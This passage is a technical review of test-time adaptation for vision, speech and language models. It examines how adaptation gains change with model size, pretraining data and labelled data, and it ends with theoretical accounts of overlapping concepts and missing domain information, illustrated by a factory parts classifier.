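When Piórczyński and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-VL's noisy activations at one layer with the exact clean ones, accuracy returned to its clean level, so the choice of layer isn't the obstacle. This is expected, since every later layer then works from clean activations. More usefully, moving the activations only part of the way towards the clean ones recovered a roughly proportional part of the lost accuracy. An imperfect correction would therefore still help if it moved each token's activations in the right direction.

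### Why averaging over the picture matters

The right direction turns out to differ from token to token. Let $\delta_{it}$ be the shift that corruption causes in token $t$ of picture $i$, with $N$ pictures of $T$ tokens each. Piórczyński and colleagues split the total squared shift into four parts:

$$\sum_{i,t}\|\delta_{it}\|^2=NT\|\mu\|^2+N\sum_t\|\mu_t-\mu\|^2+T\sum_i\|m_i-\mu\|^2+\sum_{i,t}\|\delta_{it}-\mu_t-m_i+\mu\|^2$$

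Here $\mu$ is the average shift over all tokens, $\mu_t$ the average at position $t$, and $m_i$ the average within picture $i$. The four terms measure the parts of the shift that all tokens share, that depend on position, that depend on the picture, and that remain specific to a token in one picture. Subtracting one fixed shift from every token can remove only the first term, while subtracting a separate fixed shift at each position can remove the first two.

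The token-specific remainder made up the large majority of the shift at every layer examined. Only noise and low contrast produced a sizeable shared part, which was at most 30% of the shift in an early layer. For motion blur and JPEG compression, almost all of the shift was token-specific.

An image classifier often avoids this problem because it pools the tokens, for example by averaging them into one embedding per picture. Suppose each token has a single feature, and corruption shifts it by 1 plus an independent random change with a standard deviation of 5. The average squared shift per token is 1 + 25 = 26, and the shared shift of 1 accounts for about 4% of that. Averaging 100 tokens reduces the variance of the random part to 25/100 = 0.25, so the shared part rises to 1/1.25, or 80%. Subtracting 1 then removes most of the damage to the pooled embedding, but it leaves the individual tokens,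 which the language model receives, almost as wrong as before.

Piórczyński and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier that sorted pooled embeddings into five types of scene, such as open road or night drive. It averaged 94.5% accuracy on clean pictures and 57.6% on corrupted ones, and the affine map raised the latter to 84.0%. They then tested the model on RealWorldQA questions, applying a map of the same form at the same point in the network, but to every visual token. This map recovered little or none of the lost accuracy (−4%, 4% and −1%).

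The two tests differ in more than pooling. Telling a night drive from an open road requires less detail than answering many questions about a scene, and Piórczyński and colleagues created the scene labels by clustering the same embeddings. Performance on an easier task might have recovered more even without pooling. The decomposition of the shift doesn't depend on either task, so it is the stronger evidence for their explanation.

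### Methods the experiment leaves out

These results cover one family of methods on three models that have at most 4 billion parameters and all use Qwen2.5 language models. None of the methods changed any weights or used the whole picture to correct a token, so other kinds of adaptation could still work.

Entropy minimisation looks unpromising for multiple-choice questions, though Piórczyński and colleagues didn't run it. They found that Qwen2.5-VL was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 68% of the time on clean pictures and 59% under Gaussian noise. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence carries no information. The answer letters are also a problem, because "A" stands for something different in each question, whereas a classifier's output for "bolt" means the same thing on every picture, so an update from one picture can help with the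 next.

*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) proposes changing the model by adding a learnable filter for image frequencies and small trainable components in the early layers, together less than 1% of the original parameter count. It also reports that cleaning up images with a separate restoration network recovered only a fraction of the lost accuracy and sometimes lowered accuracy further. Treating the problem as restoration, as the token-specific shifts suggest, therefore may not work.

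### Adapting a pretrained object detector

Adaptation has much more favourable results in object detection. A detector draws a box around each object and names it, so at the plant it could find several bolts in one picture. Researchers often score detectors by AP50, under which a box is correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. They rank the boxes by confidence and average the precision (the share of boxes that are correct) as the detector finds more of the objects. A perfect detector scores 100.

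Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model*, adapted Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text prompt. Like CLIP, it learned from pictures paired with text and can handle new classes without retraining. The version they used has about 165 million parameters, so it is an example of broad pretraining data rather than a very large model. They tested it on Pascal-C, which applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to pictures of 20 object classes, and compared it with Faster R-CNN, an older detector trained for those classes.

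| AP50 on Pascal-C | Frozen | Plain self-training | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.5 | 39.3 | 45.2 |
| Grounding DINO | 44.8 | 51.5 | 56.2 |

Frozen Grounding DINO nearly matches the best adapted Faster R-CNN, so better pretraining provided almost all the benefit of adapting the older detector. Adapting Grounding DINO added another 11.4 AP50 points. Plain self-training gained 8.8 points on Faster R-CNN and only 6.7 on Grounding DINO, but it closed nearly the same share of the gap between the frozen detector's AP50 and 100, at 13% and 12%. The best methods closed 21% for both detectors. These shares are only a rough guide because AP50 isn't an accuracy and the detectors differ in architecture.

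Self-training here is pseudo-labelling with a teacher and a student. The teacher predicts boxes on a lightly altered picture, and the student trains on those with a confidence above 0.3, using a strongly altered copy of the picture. After each step, the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

$$P^{*}\leftarrow\gamma P^{*}+(1-\gamma)P,\qquad \gamma=0.999$$

In the plain version, $P$ would be all the student's weights and $P^{*}$ the teacher's. Gao and colleagues instead train only a set of prompts, about 79,000 parameters or 0.05% of the total. One part is a vector added to the embedded class names. The other is ten extra tokens in each layer of the image encoder, which the layer processes together with the image's tokens.

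| Version of Grounding DINO | AP50 on Pascal-C |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 44.8 |
| All weights adapted | 51.5 |
| Text prompts only | 45.4 |
| Image prompts only, poor starting values | 41.4 |
| Image prompts only, good starting values | 53.4 |
| Text and image prompts | 53.9 |
| Text and image prompts with a memory | 56.2 |

Nearly all of the prompts' benefit comes from the image side, where the corruption is. The prompts' starting values matter because arbitrary extra tokens disrupt the encoder. With poor starting values, AP50 fell to 0.1 under both Gaussian noise and pixelation, since a teacher that finds no objects produces no useful pseudo-labels. Gao and colleagues avoid this by initializing each prompt to the average of the first test image's tokens.

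The memory stores up to 20 confidently detected objects per class. It raises the score of new boxes that resemble them, much as TDA's cache does for CLIP. It also supplies objects to paste into images where the teacher found nothing, so the student can learn from those images too. The memory compares objects using features from DINOv2, a second pretrained network. This comparison added 1.3 points to both the frozen and the adapted detector, so a small part of the total gain comes from outside Grounding DINO.

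The largest gain was on pixelated pictures, from 10.3 to 42.8, the corruption on which the affine map did almost nothing for multimodal language models. On fog and brightness, where the frozen detector already scored about 76, adaptation added about 2 points. Grounding DINO also processes a sequence of visual tokens, so having many tokens doesn't by itself rule out adaptation. Its prompts are the same for every picture, but they act through the encoder's attention layers, so their effect on a token can depend on that token and its neighbours, which the effect of a fixed shift cannot. The natural next test would be to try the same prompts on a multimodal language model under the conditions that Piórczyński and colleagues used, which nobody has done yet.

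### Where the detector's gain is smaller or more expensive

On COCO-C, which has 80 classes and scores box position more strictly, adaptation raised Grounding DINO's score from 20.6 to 26.0. An earlier method raised a Faster R-CNN with the same type of backbone from 16.0 to 21.9, so the older detector with adaptation beat Grounding DINO without it. Unlike Gao and colleagues' method, the earlier one needs stored statistics from the training data.

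Gao and colleagues' method takes 694 milliseconds per picture, compared with 213 for the frozen detector. Skipping the update on some pictures reduces this to 388 with little loss of accuracy. A Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone takes 144 milliseconds, including adaptation, and scores 22.3 on COCO-C. If the plant's detector only has to recognise a fixed list of parts, adapting the older Faster R-CNN could be faster and more accurate than running Grounding DINO frozen.

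The choice of adaptation method matters more for detectors than for classifiers. On Pascal-C, BN adaptation lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 30.5 to 15.0, and Tent lowered it to 8.3.

Adaptation helped much less when the pictures came from new settings than when they were corrupted. Across 13 datasets with subjects from aquarium animals to potholes, it raised Grounding DINO's average score from 52.8 to 54.2, while plain self-training added only 0.3 points. Some of these datasets are tiny (two have only four or five test pictures), so the detector had little to learn from.

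### Speech recognition at three model sizes

A comparison in speech recognition comes closer to isolating the effect of model size. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, comes in several sizes, from about 39 million parameters for Tiny to about 1.5 billion for Large. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) adapts three Whisper models to the same test set, LS-GS-10, using several versions of entropy minimisation. The table gives results for two of these versions. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

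| Word error rate (%) | Tiny | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 37.4 | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| EM-seq | 33.5 | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| EM-tok-b | 33.2 | 14.6 | 7.6 |

With EM-tok-b, the absolute gain falls from 4.2 points on Tiny to 1.0 on Large, but the relative error reduction stays between 11% and 12% at all three sizes. With EM-seq, the relative reduction falls from 10% to 5% to under 1% as the model grows. The EM-tok-b results show that the errors in Whisper Large were still partly correctable without labels, whereas the EM-seq results alone would suggest that a large enough speech model no longer benefits from adaptation.

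This comparison covers a single test set, and frozen Whisper Large still makes about a quarter as many errors as adapted Tiny. But the comparison shows that entropy minimisation can work on a model that generates text. One likely reason is that a word keeps its meaning from one recording to the next, unlike the letter of a multiple-choice answer, so what the model learns from one sentence can carry over to another.

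## Experiments that vary model size or training data

The three Whisper models belong to one family, which makes them easier to compare than most released models. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) applies the same adaptation methods to an OpenCLIP model with 151 million parameters, a SigLIP model with 878 million and an EVA-CLIP model with 1.1 billion. These models also differ in training data and training method, so a change in the gain could come from size, data or method. Architecture also matters, as Zanella and colleagues' method StatA shows. On a stream whose classes were loosely grouped in time, it raised the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by 1.7 points but lowered that of CLIP's ResNet-50 by 0.3 points.

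A controlled sweep changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. The plant's engineers could train the same classifier at ten sizes on the same pictures of parts, adapt each version in the same way and measure how the gain changes with size. Then they could fix the size and vary the number of training pictures. They would have to choose the adaptation settings carefully, because a learning rate that suits the smallest classifier may be too high for the largest, which would make the gain seem to shrink with size. Choosing the best rate for each size avoids this but requires labelled validation pictures.

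### Larger models gain less from retrieved neighbours

Hübotter and colleagues ran sweeps of both kinds for test-time training (TTT) on retrieved neighbours and their correct labels. They varied model size in three settings:

| Data | What grows | Parameters | What TTT changes | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | A small convolutional network | 280 to 85,866 | Last layer | 10 to 300 |
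| ImageNet | A two-layer classifier on CLIP embeddings | 0.38 to 6.1 million | Last layer | 100 |
| The Pile (text) | A Qwen2.5 language model | 0.5 to 7 billion | Small added matrices, about 1% of the parameters | 50 |

The Pile is a collection of text from many sources, including code, e-mails, academic papers and web pages. Qwen2.5 is a family of language models from Alibaba.

In all three settings, test-time training (TTT) consistently beat the same model without it, and its advantage shrank as the models grew. This fits Hübotter and colleagues' argument that TTT helps models too small to fit all the data at once. They think such models have to use the same features for many concepts.

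On MNIST, TTT raised the accuracy of a network with only 50 features before its last layer from 94.5% to 97.6%, removing 57% of its errors. It raised a better network's accuracy from 98.57% to 99.01%, removing 31%. The better network gained less, both in percentage points and as a share of its errors. Among Rusak and colleagues' more robust networks, by contrast, unlabelled adaptation removed an almost constant share of errors.

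The gain on ImageNet is much smaller. A single linear layer on CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings scored 78.33%, and TTT on 600 neighbours raised this to 79.39%, or 5% fewer errors. This classifier is also very small, so it should benefit more than most.

The ImageNet sweep keeps the CLIP encoder fixed, so it shows what happens when a larger classifier makes better use of the same features, but it can't show whether a larger encoder would need TTT less. The text sweep is the better test of size because the whole model grows. However, Hübotter and colleagues could train only models of up to 7 billion parameters on their graphics card, though they evaluated frozen models of up to 32 billion.

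On MNIST, Hübotter and colleagues found that training every weight on the neighbours gave nearly the same error rates as training the last layer alone. They ran this comparison to check whether changing only the last layer holds back large models, which have more or wider layers to adjust.

### More labelled examples at a fixed size

To test the effect of training data, Hübotter and colleagues kept the model size fixed and trained on between 1% and 100% of the MNIST and ImageNet training sets, with every class equally represented. TTT was better than ordinary training throughout, and its lead grew slightly with more data. They suggest that a larger training set contains more examples relevant to the test image.

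*Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, by Moritz Hardt and Yu Sun, reports that the average distance from a text to its nearest neighbour kept falling as the searchable collection grew.

On MNIST, the number of neighbours could also explain part of the trend. Hübotter and colleagues used 80 neighbours for every training set size. The 1% training set has only about 60 pictures of each digit, so the 80 neighbours of a "3" must include at least 20 pictures of other digits. The full set has thousands of pictures of each digit. Using fewer neighbours for the small training sets might have improved TTT there and weakened the trend.

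The sweep also varies the amount of training data and the size of the retrieval collection together, because the same pictures train the classifier and serve as its neighbours. The engineers at the plant could separate the two effects by training a classifier on 1% of their labelled parts and retrieving neighbours from all of them. If TTT then helped as much as it does with a classifier trained on all the parts, its benefit would depend on the size of the collection, not the amount of training data.

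CLIP's pretraining data stay fixed in this experiment, so the result concerns the labelled examples available for the task. It is not evidence that a model pretrained on more web images would gain more from adaptation.

### What a specialised classifier loses

TTT on neighbours adapts a classifier to one test image, and the adapted classifier can perform poorly on other images. Hübotter and colleagues tested ten randomly chosen adapted classifiers on the whole test set. On MNIST, their average accuracy was 36.4%, compared with 98.6% before adaptation. An adapted classifier has trained on a neighbourhood that may consist almost entirely of one or two digits, so little in that training preserves its accuracy on the others. On ImageNet, average accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 77.0%.

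The changes therefore have to be discarded after each prediction, so the classifier can't be adapted once to a new camera and then left unchanged, which would take less computation. Tent and similar methods can carry their changes forward because their correction is meant to suit the whole stream.

The specialised classifier is also more confident when it is wrong. TTT improved accuracy on ImageNet but made the average cross-entropy loss worse. The loss improved only when Hübotter and colleagues left out the pictures that both the original and the adapted classifier got wrong. They attribute the difference to wrong labels in the test set. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, but leaving out those pictures also hides the adapted classifier's most harmful mistakes. If a factory sent only uncertain parts to a human inspector, the inspector would never see a cracked part that the classifier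 confidently called sound.

### Text the model has and hasn't seen

Hardt and Sun introduced the language-model version of this method in 2023. They tested two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 117 and 774 million parameters, and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo from the research group EleutherAI. GPT-Neo had been trained on the whole Pile. GPT-2 had been trained on text resembling the Pile's web pages but not, for example, its GitHub code. The experiment therefore varies both model size and how closely the test text resembles the training data.

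They measured performance in bits per byte. If a text of $B$ bytes consists of tokens $t_1,t_2,\dots$, the score is

$$\mathrm{BPB}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\log_2 p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. Lower is better. Training on 50 neighbours, with one gradient step for each, cut the larger GPT-2's score on GitHub from 1.95 to 0.51. This is equivalent to raising the typical probability of each byte from 26% to 70%. On web pages, which were familiar, the score fell only from 0.96 to 0.88. Across the Pile as a whole, it fell from 1.07 to 0.85.

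A method that retrieves training text can succeed by finding a copy of the test text, and Hardt and Sun found a near-exact match for about 4% of their queries. Code is often copied, so this may have contributed to the GitHub result. They also searched with the same text they later tested on, but this made little difference. When they instead searched with the first half of each text and tested on the second, the small GPT-2's bits per byte across the Pile fell to 83% of their original value, compared with 82% before.

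*Reproducibility Report* (Zhou, Lindqvist and Li, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with 20 neighbours instead of 50. The table gives bits per byte after TTT as a percentage of the frozen model's score, so a figure over 100% means TTT made the model worse. EuroParl contains European Parliament proceedings in many languages.

| Bits per byte left after TTT | GPT-2, 117 million | GPT-2, 774 million | GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion |
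|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, original | 36% | 26% | 75% |
| GitHub, reproduction | 51% | 27% | 73% |
| EuroParl, original | 59% | 59% | 101% |
| EuroParl, reproduction | 68% | 65% | 113% |
| Mathematics, original | – | 70% | 101% |
| Mathematics, reproduction | 75% | 72% | 101% |

The two GPT-2 models are the fairer test of size, because GPT-Neo, the largest model in the table, is also the only one trained on the Pile. The larger GPT-2 model gains at least as much as the smaller one on every row where both were tested. In the reproduction, it did so with a quarter of the smaller model's learning rate. GPT-Neo seems to gain least, but this could be due to its training data rather than its size.

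Results from a fourth model support the view that training data matter more than size here. Zhou, Lindqvist and Li tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason in the style of DeepSeek's R1. It is slightly larger than GPT-Neo, yet TTT improved its score on the mathematics texts, lowering it to 78% of the original, while GPT-Neo's score got slightly worse. The Qwen model's developers haven't disclosed whether its training data included the Pile. Zhou, Lindqvist and Li suspect that its training in reasoning and chat had moved it away from this kind of text.

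This appears to conflict with the results of Hübotter and colleagues, whose larger Qwen2.5 models gained less. The likely reason is that the neighbours provide new information in one case and mostly familiar material in the other. A neighbour from GitHub contains information about code that is new to GPT-2, and a larger model can learn more from a few examples of it. The Qwen2.5 models are years newer and were probably trained on plenty of similar code and prose, so their neighbours mainly repeat what they have already learned, and a larger model needs that repetition less. Repetition can still help, since GPT-Neo's bits per byte on GitHub fell by a quarter even though it had trained on that text.

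The GPT-2 result is closer to a distribution shift because the test text differs from the training text. But the model gets thousands of words of new training text from the target setting, and a plant with an unfamiliar camera wouldn't have the equivalent labelled data. Hardt and Sun also tried dynamic evaluation, a method that needs no stored data and trains on the first half of the test text before predicting the second. On GitHub it lowered the larger GPT-2's score to 1.29, an improvement nearly half as large as the one from training on neighbours. Over the whole Pile the improvement was less than a fifth as large, and on EuroParl the score got worse. Nobody has reported dynamic evaluation across a range of model sizes on the Pile, though it would be a closer match to unlabelled adaptation.

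### From 3 to 235 billion parameters

A much wider range of sizes comes from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*. Their method leaves every parameter unchanged and adapts the model through its prompt. It processes each question in four steps:

1. The model answers the question, then rewrites it in four different ways and answers each version.
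2. The most common answer counts as correct and the others as wrong.
3. The model compares a confident answer from each group and writes down two rules, one about what to do and one about what to avoid.
4. For each later question, the method retrieves up to 30 rules of each kind and adds them to the prompt.

The signal is the agreement among the model's own outputs, as in pseudo-labelling, so adaptation doesn't require the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues tested five models on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

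| Model | Parameters | Frozen accuracy (%) | Adapted accuracy (%) | Absolute gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 69.9 | 83.1 | 13.2 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 82.5 | 87.5 | 5.0 | 29% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 89.7 | 95.3 | 5.6 | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 90.1 | 95.1 | 4.9 | 50% |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 89.2 | 95.5 | 6.3 | 58% |

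(For the largest model, the paper prints a share of 41.9%. By its own formula the share is 58.0%, and the printed figure is close to the share of errors that remain.)

The absolute gain falls by more than half, but nearly all of the drop occurs between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Between 8 and 235 billion, the gain ranges from 4.9 to 6.3 points. The share of errors removed falls and then rises, and is higher for the three largest models than for the two smallest. Adaptation removes more than half of the largest model's errors, although comparing only the first and last rows in points would make the gain seem to be disappearing with scale.

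The sweep doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because it mixes two model families and several generations. The largest Qwen3 model also uses only about 22 billion of its parameters at a time, and without adaptation it is slightly less accurate than the 32-billion-parameter model. The three largest models all start at around 90% accuracy, so the table is better evidence of how the gain depends on starting accuracy than of what happens as models keep improving.

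It is also unclear how much the models adapt to the test questions. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the retrieved rules with randomly chosen ones, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 87.41%. General advice such as counting everyone who shares the pizza may help with most school mathematics. GSM8K also involves no clear distribution shift, since the models have probably trained on ordinary problems like these.

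Zheng and colleagues also tested questions from specialised fields, which are closer to a distribution shift. On finance questions, scored by overlap with a reference answer, adaptation raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0.232 to 0.236 and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 0.225 to 0.286. The smaller model, which gained the most on GSM8K, gained almost nothing here, perhaps because it was too weak to write useful rules about finance.

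Methods that do change parameters gave mixed results on the same problems. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a version of Tent for language models lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 70.2%, and EATA lowered it to 75.1%. TLM, which trains the model to lower its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts a text), raised accuracy to 85.1%. Zheng and colleagues didn't run these methods on the larger models, so their table doesn't show whether updating parameters becomes safer or more useful with size.

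### Buying a larger model or adapting a smaller one

Adaptation can sometimes replace a larger model. On GitHub code, Zhou, Lindqvist and Li measured 1.954 bits per byte for the larger GPT-2, 0.527 for the same model after TTT, and 0.424 for GPT-Neo without TTT. TTT therefore closed about 93% of the gap to GPT-Neo, which has nearly twice as many parameters and was also trained on code. This figure is approximate because they tested GPT-Neo on only about four fifths of the GitHub texts. Most of the gap was probably due to the lack of code in GPT-2's training data rather than to its size, since TTT made much less difference on familiar web pages.

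The adapted model needs far more computing resources to run. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on one neighbour takes about as much computation as reading three texts of the same length. If the 20 neighbours are as long as the test text, GPT-2 uses as much computation as 61 forward passes. GPT-Neo has 1.7 times as many parameters but needs only one pass, so the adapted GPT-2 would use roughly 36 times as much computation. Hardt and Sun also had to store 2.1 terabytes of text and embeddings and spread the search over 180 servers. The method makes more sense when the larger model doesn't exist or hasn't seen the relevant data.

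On GSM8K, the adapted 3-billion-parameter model scores 83.1%, slightly more than the frozen 8-billion model's 82.5%. In Zheng and colleagues' timings on the 8-billion model, running all the steps in sequence took five times as long as generating a single answer. If the same ratio holds for the smaller model and computation is proportional to model size, adapting the 3-billion model takes as much computation as running a frozen 15-billion model, almost twice as much as running the frozen 8-billion one. Running the steps in parallel cuts the waiting time by at least half but doesn't reduce the computation.

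At larger model sizes, adaptation helps more than adding parameters. The adapted 32-billion-parameter model beats the frozen 235-billion-parameter model by 6.1 points, because frozen models of this kind have stopped improving with size on this test.

Labelled examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, compared Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on Banking77, which involves sorting customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. The larger model did better with a small or moderate number of examples. As more were added, the smaller model caught up, and with the largest number the larger model got worse. In a related test on the smaller model, accuracy stopped improving at around 50 to 70 examples per category, or 3,850 to 5,390 examples in one prompt. These results come from a single benchmark.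 Because the examples have correct labels, the results show how task information can compensate for size, not what unlabelled adaptation can do.

Storing more parameters can also replace adaptation without making each prediction much slower. On MNIST, Hübotter and colleagues grouped the training images into clusters and trained a separate last layer, or expert, for each cluster in advance. Each test image then goes to the expert for the nearest cluster. With more experts, accuracy approached that of test-time training, while each prediction took about as much computation as with the ordinary network. But their largest version had 50,000 experts for 60,000 training images. Experts trained in advance would also not help with kinds of images that first appear after the classifier is deployed.

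### Labels, shift and the missing experiment

The neighbour experiments cover a narrower case than the plant's, because they use correct labels or training text and most of their test data resemble the training data. When models adapt without labels, a larger model also produces better pseudo-labels, which could offset some of the decline that Hübotter and colleagues measured. Their result therefore can't be applied to a method such as Tent on noisy pictures. Of the comparisons across sizes within one model family, the Whisper test is closest to that case, and its result depended on which version of entropy minimisation was used.

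There is even less evidence on pretraining data. A brief search found no study that varies only the amount of pretraining data and measures how much unlabelled adaptation improves performance under a shift. Huang and colleagues, who ran the most controlled comparison of methods for CLIP, mostly keep the encoder fixed and vary the adaptation method.

*A Simple Efficiency Incremental Learning Framework via Vision-Language Model with Nonlinear Multi-Adapters* (2026) compares CLIP models pretrained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs, on 400 million and two billion LAION pairs, and on the billion pairs of DataComp, another public collection. The model pretrained on two billion LAION pairs scored highest in every comparison, and OpenAI's scored lowest. However, the task was incremental learning, in which a model learns new classes in stages from labelled pictures, rather than test-time adaptation.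 The scores also measure only final accuracy, so they don't separate each model's starting accuracy from what it gained.

Rusak and colleagues' two ResNeXt101 networks, one pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, therefore remain the closest test. However, they cover only two amounts of training data and also differ in other ways.

The missing experiment could use existing adaptation methods and public CLIP models of the same size, trained on 80 million, 400 million and two billion LAION pairs. Researchers could test all three models with DeYO on ImageNet-C and with a method such as ECALP on the natural shifts, choosing the learning rate separately for each model. Ideally, the models would have been pretrained on the same number of samples, counting repeats, because the benefit of a larger dataset can depend on how long training lasts. Reporting each model's error before and after adaptation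 would show whether more data leaves fewer errors to correct, makes the remaining ones harder to correct, or both.

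## What theory predicts

There are theoretical reasons to expect the gain from unlabelled adaptation to shrink as pretraining scale grows in some cases and persist in others. The plant's frozen classifier might make mistakes because it is too small to fit every kind of part at once, because it lacks information such as which production line a picture came from, or because its parameters are a poor starting point for the new pictures. A larger model should fix a lack of capacity, but it can't recover information that isn't in the picture.

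Wakayama (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training*, splits a predictor's average squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M-Y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(M-M^{*})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\text{data})\big]$$

Here $M$ is the prediction, $Y$ is the correct answer and $M^{*}$ is the best possible prediction from the available data. Better training and better adaptation can reduce only the first part. The second part depends on which data are available. A model that uses one picture at a time can have more unavoidable uncertainty than one that also uses the last thousand pictures from the line.

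### Too many concepts for too few features

Hübotter and colleagues use a model of how networks store concepts to explain why training on retrieved neighbours helps. They assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in its feature space. There are $d_1$ concepts, each picture activates at most $s$ of them, and the correct output is a weighted sum of the active ones. The network has far fewer features ($d_2$) than there are concepts, so the directions overlap.

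The overlap causes errors when a single linear layer has to handle all the concepts at once. In the smallest case, two kinds of part share one feature, and the classifier should give both a score of 1 for "sound". Each kind has a feature value of +1 or −1, chosen at random, and the layer multiplies it by one weight. If the values match, the right weight gives both parts a score of 1. If they differ, no weight is right for both, and the best compromise is a weight of zero, with a squared error of 1. The two cases are equally likely, so the average squared error is one half.

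The constructed example in the paper extends this to $d_1$ equally common neighbourhoods of pictures, each with its own concept. A random unit vector of $d_2$ features represents each concept, and the correct output is again always 1. Fitting one layer to all of them amounts to projecting a vector of $d_1$ ones onto a random subspace with $d_2$ dimensions. On average, the projection keeps a share $d_2/d_1$ of the squared length, so

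$$\text{expected global error}=1-\frac{d_2}{d_1}.$$

With 4,096 concepts, the error is 0.875 for a model with 512 features and zero for a model with 4,096. The formula doesn't include the number of training pictures, so even unlimited data would leave the smaller model's error at 0.875.

TTT has to fit only the neighbourhood of the current picture. If the vector $p$ represents that neighbourhood's concept, using $p$ as the weights gives an output of $p\cdot p=1$, so the error in this noiseless example is zero whatever the model's size. For noisy labels and several active concepts, Hübotter and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error of the order of

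$$\frac{\sigma^2\,s\log(d_1/s)}{k},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise and $k$ is the number of neighbours. The number of features matters only in that there must be enough of them to represent the local rule. The bound also requires several assumptions:

- Pictures that are close together in feature space activate similar concepts.
- A few concepts are enough to explain the labels in a neighbourhood.
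- Within a neighbourhood, the features are linear combinations of the concepts.
- TTT finds a solution that uses only a few concepts.
- The neighbours differ enough to separate the effects of the relevant concepts, and the noise in their labels is independent.

The ImageNet experiments support some of these assumptions. Hübotter and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses CLIP's 512 features as 4,096 candidate concepts, of which 16 are active in each picture. A set of 50 neighbours activated about 180 concepts in total. A local classifier restricted to about 40 of these was as accurate as one using all the reconstructed features, and the two made the same prediction on about 89% of pictures. However, the proof requires TTT to find a solution with few concepts, a constraint that ordinary TTT doesn't have.

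The bound is also loose at these sizes. With $s=16$ and $k=50$, it equals 1.8 times the noise variance, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The bound shows how the error should change with more neighbours or fewer active concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that 50 neighbours are enough.

One of the ImageNet results fits the explanation poorly. If overlapping concepts caused most of the errors, separating them should help the ordinary classifier too. But a linear classifier trained on the whole dataset scored 71.3% with the 512 reconstructed features and 71.5% with the 4,096 concepts, a difference within the margin of error. TTT added 1.2 or 1.3 points in each case. Either the autoencoder didn't find the right concepts or much of TTT's gain comes from something other than separating them.

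The constructed example proves that one linear layer can fail where a local one succeeds, but not that real models fail for this reason. Since the correct output is always 1, adding a constant term to the layer would solve the problem. Random labels of +1 and −1 would remove this shortcut without changing the formula, but a nonlinear classifier could still fit them. Nobody knows how many concepts real images contain, so the formula can't predict the size at which TTT stops helping. The formula also assumes correct labels and no distribution shift.

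The predicted pattern matches the results for TTT on retrieved neighbours, where TTT's lead shrank as models grew and widened slightly with more labelled data. But it doesn't match Rusak and colleagues' results for adapting convolutional networks without labels, where ResNeXt101 benefited as much as the smaller ResNet-50 after the same training.

### Information that one picture doesn't contain

A dark line across a bolt might be a crack at one plant and a harmless machining mark at another. If the pictures from the two plants look alike, a classifier trained on both can't tell which meaning applies. Let $X$ be the picture, $Y$ its label and $D$ the domain, here the plant. The best classifier that sees only the picture predicts $p(y\mid x)$, and the best one that also knows the plant predicts $p(y\mid x,d)$. The difference between their average log losses is

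$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(Y\mid X,D)}{p(Y\mid X)}\right]=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,D)=I(Y;D\mid X).$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. The difference $I(Y;D\mid X)$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the plant reduces that uncertainty once the picture is known. It depends on the mixture of domains and not on the model. More pictures from the same mixture bring the classifier closer to $p(y\mid x)$, but they don't reduce the loss of $p(y\mid x)$ itself.

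Suppose the two plants are equally common and a dark line means a crack 90% of the time at one and 10% at the other. A classifier that can't tell the plants apart should give a crack a probability of 50%. Its average loss is 1 bit, and it is right half the time. A classifier that knows the plant has a loss of

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1=0.47\text{ bits}$$

and is right 90% of the time. The missing 0.53 bits would remain however large the first classifier became.

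Scale can still help if the picture contains a clue about the plant, because a larger model might learn to use one that a small model would overlook. If the background identifies the plant with 90% certainty, the best single-picture classifier assigns the more likely label a probability of 82%, and its loss falls to 0.68 bits. Knowing the plant for certain would reduce the loss by another 0.21 bits.

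A batch of unlabelled pictures can supply the missing information. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) train a classifier on labelled data from many domains and give it two inputs, the example to classify and the distribution of unlabelled examples from the same domain. They prove that if this distribution determines the labelling rule, the ideal classifier of this kind does as well in each new domain as one designed for that domain. The proof assumes that the classifier receives the exact distribution, which would take unlimited unlabelled examples.

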